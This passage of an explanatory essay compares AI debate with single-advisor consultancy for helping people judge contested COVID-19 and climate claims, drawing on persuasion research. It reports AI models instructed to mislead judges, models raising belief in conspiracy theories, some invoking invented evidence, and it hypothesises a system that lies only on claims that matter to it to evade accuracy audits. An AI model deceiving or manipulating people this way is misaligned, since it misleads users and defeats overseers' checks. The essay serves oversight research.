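O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 such meta-analyses, including O'Keefe's own but not Eisend's, which counted the same participants more than once. Across all 107 studies in O'Keefe's meta-analysis, with 20,111 participants, the average correlation between two-sidedness and persuasiveness was −0.002. The average is this close to zero partly because refuting opposing arguments makes a message more persuasive, while only mentioning them makes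 it less persuasive, and the two effects roughly cancel.

O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which the result of the next similar study should fall. For two-sided messages, it ran from −0.277 to 0.273. A persuader who switches to a two-sided message could therefore gain or lose quite a lot, and the average doesn't show which. Knowing more about the audience or the message seldom helps predict the result. For 15 of the 30 design choices, there were enough studies to calculate intervals for narrower conditions, and 90 of those 93 intervals still included both gains and losses. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that these results concern the difference between two messages. Two formats can be equally persuasive because both work very well, as in the radio experiment.

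The content of a message seems to matter more than its format. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones (average correlation 0.19), and messages with more evidence were more persuasive than those with less (0.225). The amount of evidence was one of only two design choices out of 30 whose prediction interval lay entirely above zero. This is a mixed result for AI debate because judges respond to evidence, but a debater might also win by quoting more sources than the opponent, regardless of the sources' quality.

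### Two speakers in place of one

The speaker of a two-sided message chooses which objections to mention, so they can pick weak ones and answer them without facing a reply. A debater cannot do this, because the opponent chooses the objections, tries to make them succeed, and can reply if the debater misstates them.

In the consultancy about air conditioning, the advisor argued for the wrong answer by granting the judge's objection and then explaining it away, which is in effect a refutational two-sided message. O'Keefe's results suggest that this is slightly more persuasive than ignoring the objection. An advisor who is skilled at refutation is therefore more convincing on both true and false claims, and the judge gains nothing on balance if the advisor argues for the wrong answer half the time. In a debate, both sides have that skill, and the judge should benefit as long as flaws are easier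 to find in a false case than in a true one.

Other research has found that people who think harder about a message become more sensitive to the quality of its arguments. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* points out that speakers with poor arguments have no reason to encourage this scrutiny. Their opponents in a debate do, which is probably the best argument from the persuasion literature for hearing two speakers instead of one. But judges with strong beliefs already scrutinize the side they disagree with more closely, as Taber and Lodge's students did, and a debater who shares their view gives them more material for doing so.

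Omissions should also do less damage in a debate. Each debater openly argues for one side, so the judge has no reason to expect either to be complete, and the opponent can bring up whatever is missing if it knows about it. But if both debaters are copies of one model, neither will mention an important fact that the model doesn't know, and the judge may assume after hearing both sides that nothing is missing.

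In a debate, unlike a single speech, the order of the speakers may also matter. In 1925, the psychologist Lund presented students with two sides of an issue and concluded that the first side has the advantage. Hovland and Mandell repeated the experiment with the order balanced, and most of their groups favored the side they heard last. According to Cohen, the first side does gain an advantage if listeners state their position publicly before they hear the second. In one experiment, the second side moved people less if they had written down their opinions for publication after hearing only one side. Writing opinions anonymously had no such effect.

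Rahman and colleagues' judges committed to an answer before the debate began, but they gave it to researchers, not to people who knew them. Cohen attributes the effect of publication to a wish to look consistent in front of others, so a private answer should do less to fix a judge's opinion. However, debater B always spoke last in each round of these debates, so a preference for the latest argument could have favored B. Carro and colleagues' simultaneous turns solve only part of this problem, because a person reading the transcript still has to read one debater first.

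### Competing frames

Political scientists have studied two opposed speakers more directly in research on *framing*, which means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes one consideration over others. For example, people are more willing to allow a hate group's rally when a newspaper presents it as a matter of free speech than when the newspaper presents it as a threat to public safety.

Until the early 2000s, most framing experiments gave each person only one side's frame, and the large effects made public opinion look easy to manipulate. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault pointed out that people usually hear both sides in politics. They ran survey experiments on government spending for the poor and on whether to allow a rally by an extremist group. People who heard one frame moved in its direction, while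 those who heard both were more likely to take the position that fitted their general political principles.

Sniderman and Theriault considered this result good news, and for a policy question it probably is. Someone who values free speech more than order should end up supporting the rally, and competition between arguments prevents a clever speaker from talking them out of it. For a factual claim, the same result would be bad news. Values don't help a judge decide whether most people who recover from the coronavirus make antibodies, and a judge who hears two opposing arguments and then falls back on a general distrust of health authorities has learned nothing from the debate.

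Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, showed that this fallback is not automatic. Their experiments, on a hate group's rally and a plan to limit urban growth, also varied how strong the frames were and how often people encountered them. Two competing strong frames largely cancelled each other out. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, the strong frame had more influence, and the weak one could even push people further towards the other side. Repeating a frame mattered much less than its strength. They concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but doesn't remove it.

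This is more encouraging for AI debate, because it means that people who hear two sides can tell the better argument from the worse one. But Chong and Druckman measured strength by asking other people which frames they found effective, so a strong frame in their sense is one that appeals to people, whether or not it rests on good evidence. If the false side of a contested claim has the more appealing argument, competition between the two arguments would favor the false side. If both arguments are appealing, a judge may well return to their general belief.

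### False balance

Journalists often quote one person from each side of a dispute, even if nearly all experts are on one side. Critics call this false balance, and worry that it makes settled questions look open. *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (Dixon and Clarke, 2013) tested this with the claim that vaccines cause autism, which the evidence contradicts. Each of 327 students read a news article with claims for and against a link, an article with only one of the two sides, or an article on an unrelated subject. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and were more likely to believe that experts were divided. In the statistical analysis, the belief that experts were divided accounted for the lower certainty.

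Hearing from both sides can distort people's view of expert opinion, even when they know how many experts are on each side. In Derek Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), all participants saw how many members of an expert panel agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling issues on which the panel nearly all agreed from those on which it was split. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

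An AI debate with assigned sides also gives both debaters equal time on every claim, including those that almost no expert disputes. Mainstream judges have the most to lose, because many of them start out right. Suppose such a judge is 95% sure of a true claim, hears a fluent case against it and finishes 75% sure. The judge's answer is still right, so accuracy doesn't fall, but the Brier penalty rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625. If the judge had started at 60%, the same 20-point drop would have caused a harmful switch to the wrong answer.

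The damage may be smaller in a debate than in a news article, for two reasons. Koehler's experts commented without answering each other, whereas a debater can explain why the opponent's evidence is poor. A judge who knows that the researchers assigned the sides also has less reason to treat the disagreement as a sign of what experts think. Neither reason is conclusive. In the antibody debate that ended in a harmful switch, the honest debater did reply, but the judge found the reply unconvincing. Koehler's participants had the information they needed to ignore the two comments, but the comments still affected them.

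The mere existence of a second side affects the judge's impression, even though it is irrelevant to which side is right. One remedy would be to let both debaters choose their answers, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed, so that they could agree on settled questions. Another is for the honest debater to explain how strongly experts agree and why, but Koehler's results suggest that just stating how many experts are on each side won't be enough.

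### Votes in online debates

Debate.org may be the closest everyday equivalent to a judged debate on contested topics. On this website, two people argued opposite sides in rounds and other users voted on the result. Voters recorded which side they agreed with before and after the debate, and who had made the more convincing arguments. Many users also listed their political and religious views on their profiles. Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie (2018) collected tens of thousands of these debates for *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*.

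Earlier researchers had tried to predict from an argument's wording whether it would persuade people. Durmus and Cardie suspected that some of the apparent effect of language came from who was reading. They trained models to predict which debater would convince a given voter, some using features of the debaters' language and others using whether the voter shared a debater's political or religious ideology. Shared ideology was the better predictor.

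This is evidence that people with strong views tend to favor their own side even after reading a full debate with rebuttals, but its bearing on AI debate is limited. Voters chose which debates to read, so those who voted on a religion debate were probably the people who cared most about religion. The site had no answer key, and many topics were about values, so a voter who sided with their own ideology had not necessarily made a mistake. Durmus and Cardie's features may also have missed much of what makes an argument good, in which case the comparison understates the effect of the arguments.

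The voters could also see the debaters' profiles. A conservative voter might favor a conservative debater out of loyalty to the person or because they share beliefs about the topic, and the votes don't show which. Two copies of the same AI model have no such profiles, so judges can't favor one out of personal loyalty, but they can still favor the one arguing for what they already believe.

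## Do people judge COVID-19 and climate claims better after an AI debate than after one AI advisor?

Unlike votes on Debate.org, the judges' answers in Rahman and colleagues' experiment could be scored as right or wrong, because every COVID-19 claim was labeled true or false. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it. With a single AI advisor, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

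People judged these claims better after a debate than after a consultancy, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers ran the consultancies first and then picked the more thoughtful judges for the debates, which may explain some of the gap.

### Choosing the judges

Rahman and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They wanted judges who already had a view, so they filtered for English speakers in the United States who had said whether they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines. Of the 39,736 people who matched, 650 completed a survey about their background, politics, and views on the virus, vaccines and masks.

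The researchers shortlisted 158 people who had given clear and consistent answers, keeping the group demographically balanced. From these, they chose 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views and 34 with skeptical ones, based on how long people had taken and how thorough they had been. The researchers accept that these judges don't represent the American population. The judges were probably more careful than most people, which should help them both with a debate and with a single advisor.

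All 68 judges took part in consultancies, and 51 of them went on to the debates. After the researchers removed incomplete and suspiciously quick sessions, 448 sessions remained in each format, an average of 6.6 consultancies for each of the 68 judges and 8.8 debates for each of the 51.

### Choosing the claims and sources

The researchers had a language model screen the claims against six criteria. Both answers had to seem plausible to a non-expert, even after careful thought, and people's existing beliefs had to be able to affect their first judgment. Each claim had to contain checkable facts, and its wording couldn't give the answer away. It also had to be the sort of claim fact-checkers deal with, and it couldn't be vague or depend on the date, as case counts do.

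GPT-4o then matched the claims to the survey questions each judge had answered, and each judge got at most 15 claims. For example, the survey asked whether hydroxychloroquine is an effective treatment, and one of the claims is that it consistently improves the prognosis of hospitalized patients.

The matching can't have worked equally well for every claim. Two of the claims are that flight has allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses and that talking produces droplets that can stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. Few people have firm opinions about either, even if they do about vaccines. Some of the improvement after debates may therefore have come from filling gaps in people's knowledge, which is easier than overcoming a strong belief.

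The debaters and advisors drew on the top 15 Google results for each claim. The researchers had GPT-4o expand the short extracts from these pages so that there was enough to quote. A debater might therefore quote GPT-4o's version of a page instead of the page itself, although the researchers say they took care to keep these versions accurate.

Reliable sources were easy to find, while finding misinformation often required targeted searches of unreliable sites or looking further down the search results. The side arguing for the false answer therefore probably had weaker material. This is realistic for many topics, but debate might do worse on topics with plenty of polished misinformation.

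### Accuracy and confidence

The table shows the results for all judges combined. The second and fourth rows come from simple arithmetic on the accuracy figures the researchers report.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Right answers out of 448 | 283 | 314 | 275 | 269 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
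| Brier score if every judge's confidence had equalled the group's accuracy | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.240 |

Judges gave about 31 more right answers after the debates than before, so beneficial switches outnumbered harmful ones by the same number. After the consultancies, harmful switches outnumbered beneficial ones by about 6.

To see whether chance could produce these numbers, suppose that judges changed their answer in 150 of the 448 sessions in each format, and that each change was as likely to help as to harm. The numbers of helpful and harmful changes would then typically differ by about 12, the square root of 150. The difference for debates was 31, about two and a half times that, so they very likely helped. The difference for consultancies was 6, which is compatible with no overall effect on accuracy. The advisors may still have influenced judges, because those arguing for the right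 answer may have helped about as much as those arguing for the wrong one did harm.

Consultancy worsened calibration far more than debate did. Judges' final Brier score after consultancy was 0.335, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Their accuracy had hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase in the Brier score came from overconfidence. A judge who is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 90% sure would score about 0.33. Rahman and colleagues found that after consultancies, judges were especially overconfident when they gave high confidence ratings.

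Judges were overconfident before they heard from any AI, since both starting scores are also worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Debate improved the score to 0.231, which is slightly better than 0.25 but worse than the 0.210 that judges would have scored by stating 70% confidence every time. Even after a debate, their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

### The advantage over consultancy and the gain from debate

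Final accuracy was 10.1 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. Only 6.9 points of that gap come from people improving after debate. Another 1.4 points come from accuracy falling after consultancy, and the remaining 1.8 points were there before the sessions started.

For a developer choosing between debate and a single unreliable advisor, the relevant figure is the gap in final accuracy, after allowing for the head start. The 6.9-point gain, or about one extra right answer for every 14 debates, is more relevant to someone deciding whether to watch a debate at all.

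In an earlier version of Rahman and colleagues' paper, only AI models judged climate claims. The version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, includes human judges on both COVID-19 and climate claims. Rahman and colleagues report in its abstract that debate outperformed consultancy, in which one AI advises the judge, by 4 to 10% across the two topics. The upper end matches the COVID-19 result, so the climate advantage is presumably about 4 points.

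This is encouraging because debate's advantage also appears on a second topic, one that has divided Americans for much longer. But a 4-point gap could mean either that debate raised accuracy by 4 points and consultancy had no effect, or that debate had no effect and consultancy lowered accuracy by 4 points. In the second case, people would judge claims just as accurately with no AI help as after a debate.

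A gap this small is also hard to tell from chance. If about 60% of answers are right and sessions are independent, an experiment needs roughly 2,350 sessions per format for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference, but the COVID-19 experiment had 448 sessions.

### How the AI advisors argued

Debate might help because the debaters give better arguments, or because they apply more pressure. To find out how the debaters argued, Rahman and colleagues used a list of persuasion strategies that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand proposed in research on AI conversations with believers in conspiracy theories. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how prominent each strategy was, from "none" to "high". The table gives the percentage of claims for which both models detected a strategy. Where there are two figures, they are for skeptical and mainstream judges.

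| Strategy | Advisor arguing for the wrong answer | Advisor arguing for the right answer | Debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | 43, 48 | 52, 56 | 67 |
| Alternative explanations | 30, 35 | 29, 25 | 23, 27 |
| Encouraging critical thinking | 20, 23 | 15 | 25, 28 |
| Pointing to harm | 6, 10 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |
| Pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies | 1, 2 | 3, 0 | 7, 8 |

Citing conflicting evidence was the most common strategy in both formats. Debaters did it more than single advisors, presumably because they had an opponent's evidence to answer. Debaters also pointed out inconsistencies and fallacies more often, though still rarely. Neither debaters nor advisors made much use of stories, empathy or rapport-building.

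Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that debate encourages people to reason about evidence. But the prompts told the models to cite sources and connect them to their conclusions, so the heavy use of evidence partly reflects the instructions, although the models seldom made emotional appeals, which the prompts also allowed where appropriate. GPT-4o was also one of the two raters, so it was classifying arguments that GPT-4o had written.

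More importantly, the use of evidence doesn't distinguish true cases from false ones. Advisors arguing for the wrong answer offered conflicting evidence for nearly half the claims, only 8 or 9 percentage points less often than those arguing for the right one. In the antibody debate described earlier, the debater on the wrong side cited a study that supported the other side, as the opponent pointed out.

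Advisors and debaters defending the wrong answer encouraged critical thinking more often than those defending the right one. Someone with little evidence can still ask whether a study was large enough or whether officials might be mistaken, so a judge who treats such questions as a sign of honesty will sometimes reward the wrong side.

### Selection, order and repeated sessions

The 51 debate judges were those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well in the consultancies. This selection could matter more for debate than for consultancy. In the study that introduced consultancy, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues thought more careful judges could easily have avoided many of the errors made in debates, but not those made in consultancies.

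Selection is unlikely to explain the whole 10-point gap. If the 17 judges who dropped out did an average number of consultancies, about 112 in total, the other 51 would have had to be right in about 70% of theirs to account for the gap. That would leave the 17 with an implausibly low accuracy of 30%, far below chance. If the 17 had instead been guessing, with an accuracy of 50%, the other 51 would have been right about 63% of the time, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to under 7.

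This calculation doesn't account for practice. By the time of the debates, the judges had already spent an hour or more listening to AI advisors, many of which had argued for false answers. They may have become better at spotting weak arguments, or less willing to trust any AI. They could also have become tired, which would make debate look worse. Before their debates, these judges were slightly more accurate than the full group had been before its consultancies, but no better calibrated, so they showed little sign of having learned much about COVID-19 in general. But these starting figures wouldn't reflect any improvement in weighing arguments.

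A better design would randomly assign half the judges to do debates first. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by having each person judge only one debate, though this requires many more people.

Unequal numbers of sessions are a smaller problem. Judges with more sessions count for more in the pooled accuracy, so a few of them could have a large effect on the result. For example, if one judge is right in 12 of 15 sessions and another in 2 of 5, the pooled accuracy is 70%, but the average of the two judges' accuracies is 60%.

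The results are also less certain than they would be if all 896 sessions were independent, because sessions with the same judge tend to have similar outcomes. With independent sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the 10.1-point gap would be about 4 to 16 points. If outcomes from the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about 2 to 18 points, which still excludes zero. This wider interval doesn't account for the same people judging in both formats, which could make the comparison more precise.

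Claims also repeated across sessions. With 121 claims and 448 sessions, each claim came up fewer than four times per format on average, and debates on the same claim drew on the same sources. Rahman and colleagues' regressions accounted for differences between judges but not between claims. A few claims with an especially persuasive false case could therefore shift the averages in ways that wouldn't hold for new claims.

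### Comparisons the experiment leaves out

None of the judges read the sources without AI help, although people can usually look up a COVID-19 claim. If judges who spent eleven minutes reading the same search results were also right 70% of the time, debate would be useful mainly where people can't read or understand the sources.

Such a group would also help to explain why debate worked. The 6.9-point gain might come from the debaters exposing each other's mistakes, or from the facts they quoted. Adding a group that read both sides' arguments without rebuttals, like the double consultancy described earlier, would separate these two explanations.

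The experiment also had no group that answered twice without hearing any arguments. Judges might improve a little just by reconsidering a question and explaining their answer in writing. The consultancy group did the same writing and didn't improve, which counts against this explanation, but in half of its sessions the advisor was trying to mislead the judge.

*Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* used this kind of control. Participants first described their main reservation about climate change. The most common were that climate change has natural causes (15%), feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%), and worries about the economic cost of climate policies (8%). Some participants then talked with a language model that tried to address their reservation, while others talked with it about something irrelevant. A third group saw messages about the scientific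 consensus.

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, conversations with an AI about climate made people less convinced of their reservations, while consensus messages had no significant effect on those reservations. The conversations also reduced reservations substantially among Republicans, though less than among Democrats and independents. About 35 to 40% of the effect remained a month later.

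These results show that a single AI advisor can change the minds of people who are skeptical about climate change, and that the change partly lasts. They don't measure accuracy, because feeling overwhelmed is not a factual mistake and a model can talk people out of sound objections as well as unsound ones. Consultancy did badly on COVID-19 claims, but its advisor was wrong half the time. An advisor that is usually right would be much harder for debate to beat.

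## How often must a single advisor be right to match a debate?

On Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 claims, a single advisor would probably have to argue for the right answer about 70% of the time to leave judges about as accurate as the debates did. The advisors in consultancy are right only half the time, and few people would keep consulting an assistant with that record.

### The break-even point

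Rahman and colleagues break down the consultancy results by whether the advisor argued for the right answer and whether the judge started with it. The table gives the share of judges who finished with the right answer. The debate column is calculated from the number of judges who changed their answers.

| Judge's first answer | Advisor arguing for the right answer | Advisor arguing for the wrong answer | Debate |
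|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 75% (62 of 83) | 19% (17 of 90) | 45% (74 of 165) |
| Right | 90% (121 of 135) | 49% (69 of 140) | 85% (240 of 283) |
| All sessions | 84% (183 of 218) | 37% (86 of 230) | 70% (314 of 448) |

An advisor with the right answer corrected three quarters of the judges who had started out wrong, while the debates corrected fewer than half. But an advisor with the wrong answer misled half of the judges who had started out right, compared with 15% in the debates.

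Now suppose the advisor is right in a share p of sessions and judges respond to it as they did in the experiment. Their expected accuracy is

0.839 × p + 0.374 × (1 − p) = 0.374 + 0.465 × p.

Setting this equal to 0.701, the judges' accuracy after debates, gives p = 0.327 / 0.465, or about 0.70. Each extra ten points of advisor reliability adds a little under five points to the judges' accuracy, so they would be right about 75% of the time with an advisor that is right 80% of the time, and about 79% with one that is right 90% of the time.

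The same formula shows how often an advisor must be right to avoid making judges less accurate. Judges started the consultancies with 61.4% of their answers right, and they would finish at that level with an advisor that is right about 52% of the time. An advisor that is right between 52% and 70% of the time helps, but a debate helps more.

The estimate is rough because its 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 83% even if all the sessions were independent. Some debate judges also dropped out, and if we assume they had been guessing, adjusting for their absence lowers the break-even point to about 63%.

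Judges' overconfidence after consultancies, however, raises how often the advisor must be right. If they were all 90% sure, the advisor would have to be right about 75% of the time to match the debates' Brier score.

### Would judges respond in the same way?

The calculation assumes that judges would treat a reliable advisor the same way they treated one that was right half the time, but they probably wouldn't. A judge who knows that an advisor is right 90% of the time should usually accept its answer, and one who always did so would be right 90% of the time instead of 79%.

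How much a judge trusts the advisor hardly changes the break-even point. A judge who always accepts the advisor's answer is exactly as accurate as the advisor, and so matches the debates when the advisor is right 70.1% of the time. Judges in the experiment would also be right about 70% of the time with such an advisor, so judges whose trust lies between these two levels would be too. More trust raises accuracy when the advisor is right more than about 70% of the time and lowers it when the advisor is right less often. With an advisor that is right half the time, total trust would lower accuracy from about 61% to 50%.

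The break-even estimate also assumes, less plausibly, that the advisor's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. In the experiment, the researchers assigned the wrong answers, but a real advisor tends to be wrong where the evidence is confusing or misinformation is plentiful, and people are likely to be wrong there too. In the extreme case, where the advisor errs only on claims the judge already has wrong, the break-even point would rise to about 75%, based on the figures in the table.

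The advisors, like the debaters, had instructions to put winning before honesty. An ordinary assistant that is mistaken may mention its doubts or concede when the user raises a good objection, and would then do less damage than the 37% figure suggests.

It is hard to say whether real assistants are right more than 70% of the time, because their accuracy depends on the questions. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes an audit in which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put health questions to five popular chatbots in February 2025. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The chatbots were right about 80% of the time and would beat a debate if only the highly problematic answers count as wrong, but they were right about half the time and would lose if all the problematic ones count.

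Tiller and colleagues chose questions that attract misinformation, and newer models may do better. The chatbots they tested did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, so a single reliability figure can mislead users.

### Advisors that argue for the truth

Before 2024, many researchers thought that conspiracy beliefs met psychological needs and therefore resisted evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change these beliefs had used evidence too weak or too general. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered those particular reasons over several rounds, while a control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

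Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. It also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and the analysis code differed in how they excluded participants, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The first report counted 2,190 believers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, whose 2010 work with Reifler made the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch that he and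 his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Follow-up studies tested the limits of the effect. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* describes an experiment with 955 people. The result in its title shows that the effect doesn't depend on people thinking of AI as neutral. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the finding to beliefs with deep religious and ethnic roots.

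Theories about events only days old were a harder test, because the model had no existing debunking material to draw on. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports two experiments with 1,514 Americans, one after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and one after the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some participants talked with the chatbot, some read a fact sheet with 15 cited items, and the rest chatted with an AI about cats and dogs. The conversations with the chatbot reduced these beliefs too, even though the researchers had instructed the model to admit when there wasn't enough information to reach a conclusion.

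In all these trials, the researchers had the AI argue for the side they thought was right. This corresponds to p = 1 in the formula, where judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment would be right 84% of the time. The trials are good evidence that a single honest advisor can change strong beliefs, but they can't show what happens when the advisor is wrong.

### What makes an AI persuasive

Political issues allow a more neutral test, because researchers can have the AI argue for either side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final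 ratings with those of a control group.

Instructing the models to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and canvassers' listening techniques did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the participant's opinions or background added less than half a point. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more movement.

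However, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A developer who trains an advisor to convince people may therefore lower p unintentionally. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments by Lin and colleagues with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI also persuaded people mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

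Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they did better against the AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

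| Persuader | Movement towards the assigned position, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

Of the people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with people, depending on the group. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers experienced in raising money for the charity.

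The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters who had practiced against it.

Participants were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If that holds for factual disputes, a judge can't estimate p by listening to the advisor.

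Much of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### The same system arguing for false beliefs

Policy positions cannot be scored as true or false, so they cannot show whether truth gives an advisor an advantage. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conspiracy theories, using the method of the 2024 trial to argue both for and against them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after an AI argued for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91% of these theories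 as false.

The table gives the average change in belief in the first three experiments, all of which used versions of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues' advisors raised judges' accuracy by 22 points when they argued for the right answer and lowered it by 23.5 points when they argued for the wrong one. Despite the similar averages, large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% of whom moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

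Participants in the first experiment couldn't tell which AI was misleading them. They judged both about equally unbiased and rated the misleading AI's arguments slightly stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). In an analysis of all four experiments in the same paper, the AI arguing against the theories got better overall ratings, so it isn't clear which AI people prefer. Either way, the ratings aren't a useful warning that an AI is misleading.

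Telling the model to be accurate cut its power to spread false beliefs by about two thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. Its power to correct false beliefs barely changed. If the harm from wrong advisors in Rahman and colleagues' experiment shrank in the same proportion, a single advisor would need to be right about 57% of the time to match a debate, rather than 70%. This is a guess, because it assumes that accuracy would change in the same proportion as belief, and that people chosen for their firm views would respond like people who were undecided.

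The instruction doesn't entirely remove the danger. Even in the conversations whose claims scored highest for accuracy, the AI raised belief in the theories by selecting true but misleading facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time would find nothing to object to, but an opponent in a debate could supply the missing context.

The fourth experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, more than GPT-4o had. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince.

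After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This resembles a debate in which the honest side speaks last, and it suggests that a second advisor can undo much of the harm done by a dishonest one. But these participants also learned that the first AI had deceived them, and a debate judge is never told this.

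### What a user needs to know about the advisor

The choice between a single advisor and a debate depends on how often the advisor is right about that kind of claim. If an assistant is right 90% of the time about vaccines, a user who switched to debates would lose about nine points of accuracy, or twenty if they would otherwise have trusted it completely. The same user might do better with a debate on nutrition, where the assistant may be right less often. People can't judge an assistant's accuracy from the conversation, so they need outside evidence, such as an audit in which experts check its answers on that topic.

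Users also need to know whose instructions the advisor is following, because the same model can correct a false belief or plant one depending on a prompt they never see. Suppose an advisor is right about 95% of claims unless someone has tampered with it, in which case it always argues for the wrong answer. On average, it would still match a debate as long as the chance of tampering was below about 26%. By that standard, a single advisor is a good choice for many people, even if they are fairly suspicious.

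Average accuracy is less reassuring to a developer who wants to catch an AI system that is deceiving people. Such a system could be honest about nearly everything and lie only about the few claims that matter to it, so its excellent record would not show that it is honest about those claims. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to expose even a rare lie, so the case for debate is strongest where an advisor's past accuracy is a poor guide to its next answer.

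People who trust AI most have the most to gain or lose from the choice between a single advisor and a debate. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, people with more trust in AI shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction it argued, while frequent users of AI shifted less. Political identification made no reliable difference.

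## Do the gains appear with other claims and other two-sided formats?

The COVID-19 results come from 68 people and a single topic. Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison on little-known science and technology, with similar results. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.25% to 48.75% after a consultancy. The debates very probably helped, but the judges finished only a little above chance, and the experiment was too small to establish that debate beats consultancy. Two other AI tools that show people both sides of a question did no better than ordinary search results.

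### Topics that few people know

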